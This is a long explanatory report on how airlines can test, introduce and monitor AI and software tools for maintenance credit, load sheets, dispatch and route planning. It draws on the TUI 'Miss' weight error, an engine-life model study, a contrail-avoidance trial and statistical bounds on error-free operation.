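Suppose 10,000 pump inspections include 50 with real defects. The mechanics find 90% of them, or 45, and miss 5. The model finds 96%, or 48, and misses 2. It also raises false alarms on 2% of the 9,950 healthy pumps, or 199. For simplicity, suppose the mechanics raise none.

The effect on safety depends on what the airline does with the model's 247 alarms. The figures below assume that the mechanics' errors are unrelated to the model's.

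| Arrangement | Defects missed, on average | Manual inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics inspect every pump, with no model | 5 | 10,000 |
| The airline replaces every pump the model flags | 2 | None |
| Mechanics inspect only flagged pumps and replace those they find defective | About 7 | 247 |
| Mechanics inspect every pump, and the airline replaces any pump that they or the model flag | 0.2 | 10,000 |

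The third arrangement removes more than 97% of the inspections and avoids replacing 199 healthy pumps, but it misses more defects than the mechanics did alone, because the model and the mechanics must now both detect a defect. The model finds 48 defects, and the mechanics confirm 90% of those, or about 43. The airline could avoid the additional misses by giving flagged pumps a more sensitive test. Mechanics might also inspect flagged pumps more carefully, although they may come to expect that nothing is wrong because four in five alarms are false.

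Fifty defects are also too few to show that the model is better, because its true miss rate could be as high as about 14% and the mechanics' could be as low as about 3%.

### A failure the model cannot see

Suppose that 48 of the 50 defects are worn pumps and 2 are cracked housings, and that only the cracks can drain the hydraulic system. The model uses pressure and temperature readings, which a crack does not change until the housing bursts. It finds every worn pump and neither crack, so its detection rate is still 96%. Mechanics who find 90% of each type would miss 0.2 cracks on average. Replacing them with the model would reduce total misses from 5 to 2 but increase missed cracks from 0.2 to 2.

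Repeated checks make this worse. A mechanic who overlooks a slowly growing crack has another chance to find it at the next inspection. If each inspection has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the crack and the two are independent, the chance of missing it twice is 1 in 100. The model checks the pump on every flight, but its misses are not independent, so it misses the crack each time.

The airline should therefore ask for the detection rate for each failure mode and the number of cases behind each rate. Even if the model had found both cracks, two cases would be weak evidence, since the true miss rate could still be as high as 78%. For a rare failure, an engineering explanation of how the fault changes a sensor reading may be better evidence than the test score.

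An engine study shows the same effect in a trained model. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, predicted how many more flights, or cycles, an engine could make before it failed. They used simulated data on 99 engines with faults in the fan, the compressors and the turbines. For each flight, the model received the average cruise reading from each of 13 sensors. On the standard test set of 39 engines, its typical error across all fault modes was 11.51 cycles. (This is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.)

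The model was then tested on each of the nine data files in turn, after training on the other eight. For most files the error stayed between about 10 and 13 cycles. For the file with isolated fan faults it was 19.59 cycles, and the model predicted a long remaining life while the engine was approaching failure. The average error over all nine files was 12.20 cycles, which gives little sign of this problem.

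More training might not fix this. Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three sensors, and none met their two tests for reading the fan's condition. They suggest, but did not test, that the engine's controller holds fan speed steady in cruise by changing the fuel flow, so a fan fault appears in readings that other faults also affect. Data from take-off, when the engine works harder, might reveal more.

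The result also depends on a simulation in which every engine runs until it fails, whereas airlines remove most real engines before that. Every simulated engine had a fault that kept growing and was never repaired. Part of the data preparation used the first fifth of each engine's life, which nobody could identify in service without already knowing when the engine would fail. The 11.51 figure is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on an airline's own fleet.

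### What readable rules establish

Henry and colleagues designed the model so that engineers could read it. It has 411 short rules arranged in four levels. The first estimates the health of each component from the sensors, and the second turns this into a damage score between 0 and 1. The third combines the scores for the parts on each of the engine's two shafts, and the last converts the result into remaining life. A first-level rule might be that if one temperature is high, one pressure is low and another is medium, the high-pressure compressor has lost a certain amount of efficiency.

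In this design, training to improve the life estimate cannot change the first two levels, so a damage score keeps its original meaning. If any component's estimated damage reaches 1, the predicted life must be zero. An engineer who disagrees with a prediction can find the rule behind it, which is impossible in practice with a network of a million numbers. The design is slightly less accurate as a result. On engines with several faults, its error was 8.07 cycles, compared with 6.78 when training was allowed to reshape the damage scores.

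None of this shows that the damage score is right. The rule that sets remaining life to zero relies on the model's estimated damage score, which rose only partway for the withheld fan faults while the engine wore out. The developers could have used mathematical software to prove some properties of the rules, but did not. Even a complete proof would cover only what the rules do with the sensor readings, and those readings may contain too little information about the fan.

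Readable rules make the weakness easier to find, because a reviewer can see that the fan's damage score has stopped rising. A model that outputs only a number of flights doesn't show this. But the reviewer has to know that a level score is a warning sign, and a planner who sees "60 flights remaining" probably won't check. Henry and colleagues say their model does not establish whether its answer can support an airworthiness decision. On their evidence, an airline might investigate credit for some high-pressure compressor tasks, where the model separated faults best, but should keep its fan inspections.

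### What the guidance requires and leaves open

Besides the FAA circular, two sets of documents deal directly with credit. The first is three issue papers on aircraft health monitoring (AHM) from the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board, in which national regulators coordinate the rules for developing maintenance programmes. The second is recommended practices from SAE International. *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP5987A) covers engines, and *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) covers the whole aircraft.

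| Document | What it asks for or covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AC 43-218 (2022) | An authorised airline programme for data, security, training and fallback | The manufacturer sets the performance standards |
| Issue Paper 180 (2018) | An extra step in MSG-3, in which analysts consider monitoring as an alternative to a scheduled task; it must be effective and warn early enough | Qualification of hardware and software, in the air and on the ground |
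| Issue Paper 197 (2021) | Certification aspects of AHM | With Paper 180, how to show that monitoring is effective |
| Issue Paper 211 (2023) | Determination of AHM effectiveness | Not assessed in the 2025 review |
| ARP5987A | A process and checklist for engines, with examples of past credit | Applicant and regulator agree the integrity level and any mitigation |
| ARP7122 (2025) | A process and checklist for the whole system, with integrity matched to the consequences of failure | How to measure performance, according to a review of the draft |

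Meissner and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Airbus and Delta, reviewed this guidance in 2025. They found plenty of advice on designing a monitoring system but much less on proving that its diagnoses and predictions are good enough. The issue papers required monitoring to be effective but gave no method for determining this. The SAE process called for comparing a system with human inspection but did not explain how to establish the system's performance. The review also found that European licensing standards for certifying staff still assume manual inspections. Airbus and Delta have a commercial interest in replacing inspections, but applicants still face these gaps.

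Other documents have filled some of these gaps. The review describes ARP7122 as awaiting publication, but SAE issued it in May 2025, five months before the review appeared, so a process for the whole aircraft now exists. The review also does not discuss Issue Paper 211, whose title refers to the subject that the review identified as missing from the earlier papers. An applicant should start with Issue Paper 211 and not assume from the review that no method exists.

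How to assure prediction software in detail is less settled. Rajamani thinks the recent guidance solves part of the problem and makes it harder to argue that regulators oppose these systems, but he says many challenges remain. Henry and colleagues wrote in 2026 that assurance for the analysis software was still under development. The FAA made only editorial changes when it updated its circular in December 2025.

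It is also unclear how far credit can extend to safety tasks. Henry and colleagues read the guidance as limiting credit to tasks that do not affect safety. The FAA circular seems broader, because it explains how to classify monitoring that fulfils an airworthiness limitation. An airline that wants credit for such a task should settle with its regulator whether the task is eligible before collecting years of data. SAE likewise expects the applicant and the regulator to agree case by case on the integrity required of an engine system, so one airline's approval may not predict another's.

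Past approvals offer limited help. Meissner and colleagues mention structural monitoring on Wi-Fi antenna installations and on the Boeing 737's wing centre section and aft pressure bulkhead, but the companies have not disclosed the technical details. Some of those involved plan to publish what they learned.

### EASA's two maintenance examples

EASA's guidance for machine learning has two maintenance examples. One affects when corrosion inspections happen, and the other how damage is found in images. EASA presents both as demonstrations and has only partially applied its guidelines to them, so neither is an approval.

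The corrosion tool would be Level 1B on EASA's scale of AI levels if it recommends a date and an engineer decides. The image tool would be Level 1A if it highlights possible damage for an inspector who examines every image. If it cleared images that no inspector saw, it would be deciding automatically and would become Level 2. These placements are judgements based on EASA's published definitions.

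The level does not determine whether the airline needs maintenance credit. The corrosion tool could stay at Level 1B and still need credit, because a later inspection date changes an approved interval. With the image tool, the inspection still takes place on time, but the software does part of the visual check. In Europe, mechanics must use the methods in the approved maintenance data, so that data would have to allow the tool.

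A usage-based tool also needs evidence about real damage. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many flights each of 38 places on a military aircraft's wing could withstand before a detectable crack formed. The paper judges its model against the conventional engineering calculation, so a good score shows that the model reproduces that calculation quickly, but not that cracks appear when the calculation predicts. It presents the model as a complement to existing methods. A hole drilled badly in the factory could crack early without any change in the flight data, and an inspector would still have to find the crack.

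## Checking AI support for dispatch, loading and flight planning

People preparing a flight have hours at most to correct a mistake, while a planner booking an inspection usually has days, and an airline can study the evidence for years before it drops an inspection. Software may start planning the route a day ahead, but nobody knows the final passenger count until check-in closes, and the captain may see the finished load figures only minutes before departure. If the aircraft is heavier than those figures show, the error affects the next take-off.

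### From the check-in desk to the runway

The load sheet starts with the mass of the equipped aircraft and its crew, say 42,000 kg. Staff add 15,000 kg for passengers, bags and cargo, and 8,000 kg of fuel, for a take-off mass of 65,000 kg. Airlines almost always estimate passenger mass by multiplying the numbers of men, women and children by standard weights, so counting someone in the wrong category makes the total wrong.

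Balance depends on where that mass is. The centre of gravity is at Σ*mᵢxᵢ* / Σ*mᵢ*, where *mᵢ* is the mass of each item and *xᵢ* its distance from a fixed point near the nose. If loaders put 1,000 kg of bags in the rear hold instead of the front hold 12 metres away, the centre moves back by 1,000 × 12 ÷ 65,000, or about 18 cm. The permitted range on an airliner this size is roughly a metre, so a few such mistakes could make the aircraft hard to control, even if its total mass is correct.

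The pilots use the aircraft's mass, the runway, the wind and the temperature to calculate the engine thrust and three takeoff speeds: the fastest speed at which they can still begin to stop, the speed at which they raise the nose, and the safe climbing speed if an engine fails. If the mass figure is too low, the calculated thrust and speeds will usually be too low as well.

The fuel needed depends on the route, altitude, wind and aircraft mass. Because the mass includes the fuel, the software repeats the calculation until the fuel and mass figures are consistent. On Thursday the aircraft has one air-conditioning pack out of use and must stay below a stated altitude. If the route tool never receives that limit, it might plan 5,000 kg of fuel for a trip that needs 5,750 kg at the lower altitude. The crew would then have to cover the 750 kg shortfall with fuel meant for delays and diversions.

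| Output | Check before departure | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Pilots compare the load sheet with the flight plan's estimate | A plausible difference, or a mistake in both documents |
| Balance | Loading staff report what they put in each hold | A container with the wrong weight on its label, or passengers in other seats |
| Take-off performance | Two pilots calculate separately and compare | A wrong mass that both of them enter |
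| Fuel | Pilots compare the gauges with the amount delivered | A plan that asked for too little |
| Route | Air traffic control accepts or changes it | A limit that applies only to this aircraft, such as the pack's |

None of these checks covers the whole chain. The pilots' separate calculations catch typing errors well, but they do not independently check the mass.

### The women counted as children

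TUI Airways' reservation system gave any woman titled "Miss" a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021). The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult woman. When the fault appeared, the system had been upgraded and the airline had stopped flying for several months during the pandemic.

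Staff noticed the fault on 10 July 2020, when three women on one flight were listed as children. Nobody filed a safety report. A team began checking the next day's bookings every afternoon and evening, and again in the morning where possible, and changing "Miss" to "Ms" for adults. The airline also asked check-in staff to look out for the error, but did not at first add this to their written procedures. On 17 July the programmers added software to change the titles automatically, but it worked only for passengers who had not yet checked in.

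The manual check failed over the following weekend, when the teams were not working. Online check-in for Tuesday's 05:00 flight from Birmingham to Palma opened early on Monday, before anyone had corrected the bookings. A programmer was also modifying the automatic fix that day, which may have stopped it from working. Three flights, starting with the one to Palma, left on Tuesday 21 July with wrong load sheets.

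That flight carried 187 passengers, including 38 women whom the system had counted as children. The load sheet understated the aircraft's mass by 1,244 kg. It gave a take-off mass of 64,889 kg, compared with 66,495 kg in the flight plan, and listed 65 children instead of the expected 29. The pilots noticed both differences. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because many passengers had changed their trips at short notice before the airline stopped flying. The crew accepted the load sheet after a brief discussion.

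Adding the missing 1,244 kg gives an actual mass of 66,133 kg, which is much closer to the older estimate than to the figure in the final document. The airline required a new load sheet for any last-minute change above 500 kg, but that rule could help only if somebody noticed the error.

The wrong mass had little effect on the take-off. All three speeds should have been one knot higher, and engine thrust, measured by fan speed, should have been 88.9% instead of the 88.3% the crew set. The thrust was still sufficient because the crew had cautiously allowed for a 5-knot tailwind, and in the calm air 88.2% was enough. No check had caught the wrong mass, but the AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised the safe operation of the aircraft.

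The case shows what can go wrong around any tool that supplies these figures, but it isn't evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, because this was conventional software that followed a fixed rule. The airline had tested the new system with its users and discussed passenger titles in training, but nobody had discussed or tested how a title would affect the weight assigned to a passenger. An airline connecting an AI loading tool to its reservation system should test what each field means in both systems. It should also time any temporary manual check to when the data become fixed, including at weekends.

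An error in a trained model could be harder to correct than TUI's. Once TUI understood its error, staff could search for every passenger with the title "Miss". If a model underestimated baggage only on certain combinations of route and season, staff would have no such word to search for.

### A route tool at Alaska Airlines

Alaska Airlines has used Flyways AI, a route tool from Air Space Intelligence, since 2021. It combines weather, wind and traffic data to predict conditions during a flight, then suggests routes to the dispatcher. WXXI News' *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, as saying the tool "doesn't decide the route". Delta and United also work with Air Space Intelligence.

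Popular Science's *This change shaved 5.3 minutes off flight times* reports that in a six-month trial in 2020, the software found a better route for 64% of flights, and dispatchers used its suggestions about 30% of the time. Alaska Airlines claimed an average saving of 5.3 minutes. In a later announcement, the airline reported opportunities for improvement on 55% of flights, fuel savings of 3–5% on flights longer than four hours, and more than 1.2 million gallons saved in a year.

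These figures come from the airline, and some are hard to reconcile. WXXI News reported savings of tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons would be only about 1,250 hours of flying. The airline may count the two savings differently, but an assurer would need to see the calculation. The figures also do not measure how often the tool suggests an unsuitable route.

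The dispatcher still has to check that the route suits this aircraft and flight. Alaska Airlines said in its 2021 account, *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways*, that Flyways recommends routes that "optimize our overall network, not just one flight". The dispatcher, who shares responsibility with the captain for the flight's release, has to consider the failed pack, the fuel on board, the weather at the destination and any diversion airport, and closed airspace.

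A dispatcher can confirm that a military area is closed, but cannot confirm the tool's prediction that an airport will be congested in six hours. One option is to let such predictions influence the route but not reduce the fuel carried. If an expected gap in traffic never appears, the aircraft then arrives late with its reserves intact.

The FAA's acceptance of a route may also become a less independent check. If an airline and the FAA relied on the same predictions, both could miss the same traffic problem. The agency has given Air Space Intelligence an $875 million contract to modernise US airspace planning, and Broderick (2026), in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, reported in November that an AI-powered traffic system had gone nationwide.

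### What dispatchers did with an optional plan

Better evidence of how dispatchers use such tools comes from a study at American Airlines, *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026). The study aimed to avoid contrails, the ice clouds behind aircraft that can warm the climate. Researchers from Google, the flight-planning company Flightkeys, the airline and two other institutions added a machine-learning contrail forecast to the dispatchers' normal software.

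The trial ran for 17 weeks in early 2025 on eastbound flights from the United States to Europe. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to the treatment or control group. For treatment flights likely to cause enough warming, the software offered the dispatcher at least one ordinary plan and one that avoided contrails. Participation was voluntary.

Dispatchers released the new plan for 190 of the 1,232 eligible flights, or 15%. Crews flew 112 of those as planned, or 9% of the eligible flights (the paper gives 7.8%, which does not match its counts). Satellite images showed 62% less contrail formation on these 112 flights than in the control group, but only 11.6% less across all the eligible flights. Fuel use did not differ significantly between flights with the new plan and the control group. The researchers had a stake in the result, but random assignment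 and an automated satellite measurement made after the trial make the evidence much stronger than an airline's own estimate.

In interviews, dispatchers said they used the new plans less when they were busy. They disliked climbs and descents in the middle of a flight and sometimes rejected a plan because of turbulence. The screen showed the contrail regions only from above, so dispatchers couldn't easily see why the software had changed an altitude. In two or three cases they adjusted a plan and unknowingly sent the aircraft back through the region it was meant to avoid.

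The low uptake shows that these dispatchers did not simply accept whatever the software offered. The trial included no deliberately wrong plans, so it did not measure how well they would catch a dangerous one.

### Tests of language models

There is less direct evidence on language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes assistants for flight operations mainly as proposals. One reasons in steps to generate routes around hazardous winds. Another arranges arrival slots, and its developers measured total delay and how often its plans produced conflicts. Those measures are more useful to an airline than how well the answer reads, but neither covers the fuel and aircraft limits a dispatcher must check.

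The multiple-choice test by Brooker and Hughes covers dispatch rules. The 31 models in their detailed analysis did worst on US regulations, getting 53% of those questions wrong on average, compared with 23% on airport ground operations. Eight of the nine questions that every model failed were about US rules. The models also did slightly worse on questions that required reasoning than on those that required only recall.

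Some of the failures came from mistakes in the answer key. The key was wrong about the dispatcher's duty to brief the captain, a question nearly all the models answered correctly. Brooker and Hughes corrected that answer and one other, and marked several more for review. An airline writing its own test should have a second dispatcher check the answer key. It should also use complete flight plans with planted errors, such as fuel calculated for the wrong altitude, because a model that can state a rule may still fail to detect that a plan breaks it. Brooker and Hughes limit their test to uses that are not critical to safety.

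Language models also interpret NOTAMs, the coded notices to crews about closed runways, restricted airspace and equipment out of service. *Knots* (2025) provides a set of expert-annotated notices for testing this, and notes that fixed rules and templates have not worked well on such varied text. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software company launched plain-language summaries of NOTAMs in July 2026 and kept the original notices available. A dispatcher can check a doubtful sentence against the original, but has no reason to look for a notice that the summary omits. Ordinary software can list every notice that applies to the flight by its number and flag any that are missing from the summary.

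Ryan also reports that in October the company announced agents for airline operations. One compares possible responses when an aircraft or crew becomes unavailable, gives reasons for its recommendations, and leaves the decision to staff. The company is still looking for airlines to help develop these agents, so there is no record yet of how they perform in service.

### Acceptance checks

The quickest check is a plausibility limit on the difference between the load sheet and the flight plan. Suppose this difference normally varies at random with a standard deviation of 600 kg. For a fleet of 40 aircraft flying six times a day, a limit of 500 kg would flag about 97 flights daily, far too many to investigate properly. A limit of 1,500 kg would flag about three. It would have caught the Palma flight, where the difference was 1,606 kg, but only because the flight plan's estimate was 362 kg above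 the actual mass. With a perfect estimate, the difference would have been 1,244 kg and the flight would have passed the check.

A limit on the number of children would have worked better, because 65 children instead of 29 is a surprising difference even if the total mass looks normal. Airlines should therefore set limits on the inputs as well as the result.

The second calculation needs separate data. On the Palma flight, the cabin crew could have counted the children on board and found about 27. Software could also have calculated the take-off with both the mass on the load sheet and the higher mass in the flight plan. This would have shown the crew within seconds that the difference hardly changed the speeds, and they could have used the more cautious figures while someone looked for the cause. It would not have shown whether the aircraft was properly balanced, which depends on where the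 passengers sat.

Weather and notices need to be checked at release because airspace on the route may have closed since the plan was made. At American Airlines, planning began about 24 hours before departure, while the contrail forecast changed hourly. The software should show when it last received each kind of data and block the release if any of it is too old. When a new notice or forecast arrives, the software should check the plan again, even if the dispatcher has already approved it.

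Like the pump model, a route tool should reject inputs outside its operational domain. EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for, and the American Airlines trial shows why. The researchers set the contrail forecast to zero east of 30° west, roughly mid-Atlantic, because the satellite they used for checking did not cover that area properly. A dispatcher could have read a zero there as a forecast of no contrails, when it meant that the forecast did not apply. For a route tool, the untested inputs could include an unfamiliar airport, missing wind data or the pack's altitude limit.

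A refusal is useful only if staff can still prepare the flight by hand. Alaska's dispatchers can choose a standard stored route, and the airline kept its older system for filing flight plans. Preparing load sheets by hand may be harder. If each takes ten minutes and 12 flights leave in the next hour, one person can finish only half of them in time. A timed exercise like the one for planners would test this if it covers a busy hour and includes the people on weekend duty. The airline should also decide in advance which flights it will delay.

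### How long a fast answer takes to judge

Pasha Saleh of Alaska Airlines told Popular Science that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to work out one of the tool's routes. A dispatcher who gets the route immediately could spend some of that time judging it. A fast answer is especially valuable if a storm closes the planned route shortly before departure. The safety benefit depends on whether the airline leaves the dispatcher time to judge the route.

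Suppose a dispatcher handles 24 flights in an eight-hour shift, which allows 20 minutes for each, including time spent monitoring those already in the air. If the tool suggests a new route for 55% of the flights and each suggestion takes five minutes to judge, the dispatcher spends about 66 minutes judging them. If the dispatcher accepts 30% of the suggestions and each saves 5.3 minutes, the total saving is about 21 minutes of flying. That may still be worthwhile, because jet fuel is expensive. But if the airline responds to the tool by giving each dispatcher 32 flights, there are only 15 minutes for each, and the easiest way for dispatchers to save time is to stop examining the suggestions.

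The airline can reduce the pressure by setting a cutoff, say 45 minutes before departure, after which the tool stops offering routes that only save fuel but still warns about storms and closed runways. The screen can show how a suggested route differs from the standard one and why, including the altitudes that the American Airlines dispatchers could not see. If the dispatcher has no time to judge a suggestion, the flight should keep the ordinary plan, which has already passed its checks.

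A busy dispatcher could ignore a contrail plan, but a flight cannot leave without a load sheet. The crew at Birmingham had to accept theirs, have it corrected or delay the flight. An airline that wants crews to question a number like 65 children has to let them leave ten minutes late so that someone can count the children.

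## Putting the tool into service, monitoring it and changing it

An airline can learn from acceptance tests how a tool handled the test cases, but not how it will handle the current defects, timetable and staffing. It can find that out safely by giving the tool influence over real decisions in stages. No aviation rule sets these stages for a planning tool. Issue 02 of EASA's guidance says that an AI system used in crew training should overlap with the existing method when it enters service, so that the organisation can confirm the system works safely. For maintenance, it says only that organisations should qualify and calibrate new equipment.

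### Four stages

The table applies the overlap to the invented airline's scheduler. The figures and job titles are illustrative.

| Stage | Entry condition | Exit condition | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | The supplier has frozen a version, and the airline has written its pass criteria | No missed limit in 12 months of past data or in the airline's worst weeks | Engineer who owns the tool |
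| Running beside the planners, without effect | Replay passed; live data connected | Three months, including a timetable change; wrong due dates shown to be rarer than 1 in 1,000 | Head of maintenance planning |
| Limited use with full checking, on ten aircraft and then all 40 | Due-date checker working; planners trained; timed exercise without the tool passed | Six months with no overdue task; planners and checker together catch every seeded error | The CAMO's continuing airworthiness manager |
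| Reduced checking | New risk assessment approved | None; any serious trigger restores full checking | The same manager, with the safety manager's agreement |

When engineers replay a past day, they should give the scheduler only the data that planners had on that day. If somebody corrected an inspection date on 14 March, the replay of 10 March must use the uncorrected date, or the test will be too easy. Engineers should compare the output with due dates recalculated from the maintenance programme and the signed work records, rather than with the planners' old schedules, which may contain mistakes.

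When the scheduler runs alongside the planners, they should not see its plan until they have issued their own. The airline also has to restart the scheduler each day from the aircraft's actual condition. Otherwise, if the scheduler put a pump test on Monday and the planners put it on Tuesday, the scheduler would plan on Tuesday morning as if the test had already been done.

People first act on the tool's output during limited use. Planners can reschedule ten aircraft by hand if the tool fails, but ten aircraft barely compete for hangar space, so the airline needs a period with all 40 before it reduces any checks. After that, planners read only the flagged assignments and a random sample instead of every assignment, while the due-date checker continues to test every plan.

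An airline may reasonably never let the tool release schedules without planners' review. Liu and colleagues argue that better model performance does not by itself justify giving a model more control over what the organisation releases. They treat systems led by a conventional solver and systems led by a model as alternative designs rather than stages of maturity. They also point out that routine use of a system does not show that its users have automated the release of schedules. A supplier's list of satisfied customers is therefore weak evidence for dropping the planners' review, unless those customers have dropped theirs and measured the result.

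### What error-free operation can prove

The exit condition of 1 in 1,000 comes from a short calculation. If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

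*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A run of 3,000 decisions without an error supports a claim that the scheduler makes at most 1 error in 1,000. Claiming at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million error-free decisions. If the scheduler places 200 tasks a night, the airline would reach 3,000 decisions in 15 nights and 3 million in 41 years.

One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the airline would need about 4,700 decisions to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. Restarting the count after fixing the fault is legitimate if the fix really changed the tool and engineers have tested it. But a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions has a 5% chance of making any given 3,000 decisions without an error. An airline that restarts the count after every error will therefore eventually record 3,000 error-free decisions in a row, on average after about 19,000 decisions, or three months, even if the tool has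 not improved.

The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, but a night's 200 assignments are not, because they share one timetable and one set of records. A bad data transfer could spoil many of them together. For a fault that affects a whole night's plan, 15 nights without an error count as only 15 trials, and the fault could still occur on up to 18% of nights. A common correction for partly related decisions divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly they are related. With *m* = 200 and *ρ* = 0.05, the 3,000 decisions count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 90. An airline that has recorded no errors cannot estimate *ρ* from its records, so it has to assume a value and justify it.

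Unnoticed errors also weaken the inference. If reviewers catch 85% of wrong outputs, as in the seeded test of deferrals described earlier, the bound becomes 3/(0.85 × *n*), or about 1 in 850. For a task missing from the database, the detection rate may be close to zero, in which case even a long run of nights without a reported error would not show that such errors are rare.

The bound is also an average across all 3,000 assignments, and EASA notes that estimates of a model's error in operation are averages too. If only 30 of the assignments concerned flight controls, the error-free record supports an error rate of no more than about 1 in 10 for those 30. The count restarts after every change to the model, unless engineers can show that the change could not have affected the decisions already counted.

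### Evidence that can fill the gap

Waiting 41 years is impractical, so a claim near 1 in a million needs other evidence. The independent due-date checker helps most. If the scheduler makes 3,000 decisions without an error and the checker catches all of 3,000 deliberately wrong ones, the scheduler's error rate and the checker's miss rate each have an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. Together, these 6,000 cases suggest that about 1 decision in a million would be wrong and get past the checker.

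That multiplication is valid only if the scheduler's real errors resemble the planted ones and whatever causes them does not also affect the checker. EASA wants applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. The combined figure also has a lower confidence level than its parts, because two 95% bounds guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold.

Airlines that use the same version could pool their results. Ten similar fleets would cut the 41 years to about four, though a supplier error would appear in all ten. For due dates, an engineer's review of the code that enforces each limit is probably stronger evidence than operating results, pooled or not, because it covers cases that have not happened yet. Engineers cannot review a trained model in this way, so the evidence for it has to come from learning assurance and from tests in the difficult parts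 of its operational domain.

### Monitoring within existing duties

Section 121.373 of the US rules, reproduced in the FAA's *Continuing analysis and surveillance* (2022), already requires each airline to have a system for analysing the performance and effectiveness of its inspection and maintenance programmes and correcting any deficiency. The duty applies whether the airline or someone else does the work, so an airline cannot leave monitoring to the company that hosts its scheduler. The FAA's *Developing and Implementing an Air Carrier Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System* (2010), which is still active, adds that airlines use the system to optimise their programmes as well as monitor them.

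According to AviationPros' *Management Matters*, some airlines split this duty between two departments. A quality group audits people and suppliers, while a reliability group collects and analyses data. Both could miss a scheduling error. An auditor may find that the planners followed their procedure exactly. The reliability programme, which tracks things like component failures and delays against alert levels, will show nothing unusual, because an overdue pump usually still works. The airline therefore has to assign one of the groups to count the tool's errors.

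Reliability data also become harder to interpret once people act on predictions. If mechanics replace every pump the model flags, pump removals rise and pump failures fall. The airline cannot tell from those totals how many of the removed pumps would have failed, so it needs the workshop findings to estimate that number.

The airline decides what to do about the results through its safety management system, its formal process for finding and controlling hazards. US rules require airlines to check whether their risk controls work and to repeat the risk assessment if they don't. If the checker blocks three plans in a month for the same reason, the safety manager should ask whether the original assessment underestimated that error, even though no aircraft flew with overdue maintenance.

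If an aircraft has flown with maintenance overdue, the airline may have to tell the regulator. European law lists incorrect control of scheduled maintenance among the occurrences that individuals must report. They have 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence to report it, and the organisation then has another 72 hours to notify its authority. EASA's *NPA 2025-102* (2025) proposed new guidance for CAMOs on these reporting rules, and the agency has since aligned its guidance with them, so older procedures may need revising. American airlines must report specified failures and defects in aircraft, but they would more likely use the voluntary disclosure described earlier to tell the FAA about an overdue inspection that revealed no defect.

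EASA's proposed AI rules would add to these duties. The agency told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. EASA already plans to rely on such monitoring for equipment on aircraft. Guillaume Soudain, who manages its AI programme, said continuous safety assessment would support an AI traffic-detection system once it entered service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

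### Indicators that lead to action

In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before a system enters service. It also asks them to collect data on near misses. EASA says more specific guidance for maintenance still has to be written, so the triggers below are illustrative and use the scheduler and the hydraulic-pump model as examples.

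| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed limits | One aircraft flies with an overdue task, or the checker blocks a plan and nobody can explain why | Ground the overdue aircraft; restore full checking; recheck every plan from that version |
| Overrides | Fewer than 80 or more than 145 in four weeks, against a usual 112 | Specialists recheck a random sample of assignments |
| False alarms | Three healthy pumps flagged in a month, against a usual one every two months | Check sensors and recent changes before removing more pumps |
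| Late warnings | One warning that leaves less than ten days to replace a pump | Test the pump now; restore the scheduled test if the airline had dropped it |
| Data gaps | Two days without a valid reading where the airline has dropped the test; elsewhere, 5% of a week's flights | Do the manual test, or show the pump as unmonitored |
| Fleet changes | Daily flying differs by 5% from the scheduler's figure, or a new part number or route lies outside the tested range | Correct the data; rerun the checker; retest that part of the domain |

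The override limits are based on random variation. At 200 assignments a night, planners see 5,600 in four weeks and would override about 112 if the usual rate is 2%. The standard deviation is about 10.5, so counts outside roughly 80 to 145 are unlikely to be due to chance. Because overrides tend to cluster on bad nights, an airline with a long enough history should use the variation in its own records instead.

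If managers rank planners by how often they disagree with the scheduler, planners will stop disagreeing and the counts of disagreements will be useless. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that nobody should use pilots' operational data to punish them. Planners and engineers have the same interest in not being punished with their data.

These indicators are also meant to reveal drift, a gradual change that makes the original evidence for a model out of date. If the inputs change, for example because the airline opens routes to hotter airports, software can detect it at once by comparing new readings with the operational domain. Drift is harder to detect when the inputs look normal but their meaning has changed. If the pump workshop switches to a new seal material, the same drop in pressure might come 50 flight hours before failure instead of 120. Only real outcomes would reveal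 this, and the fleet of 80 monitored pumps has only about three real defects every two years. If the model began missing one in five, the airline would wait more than three years on average for the first miss.

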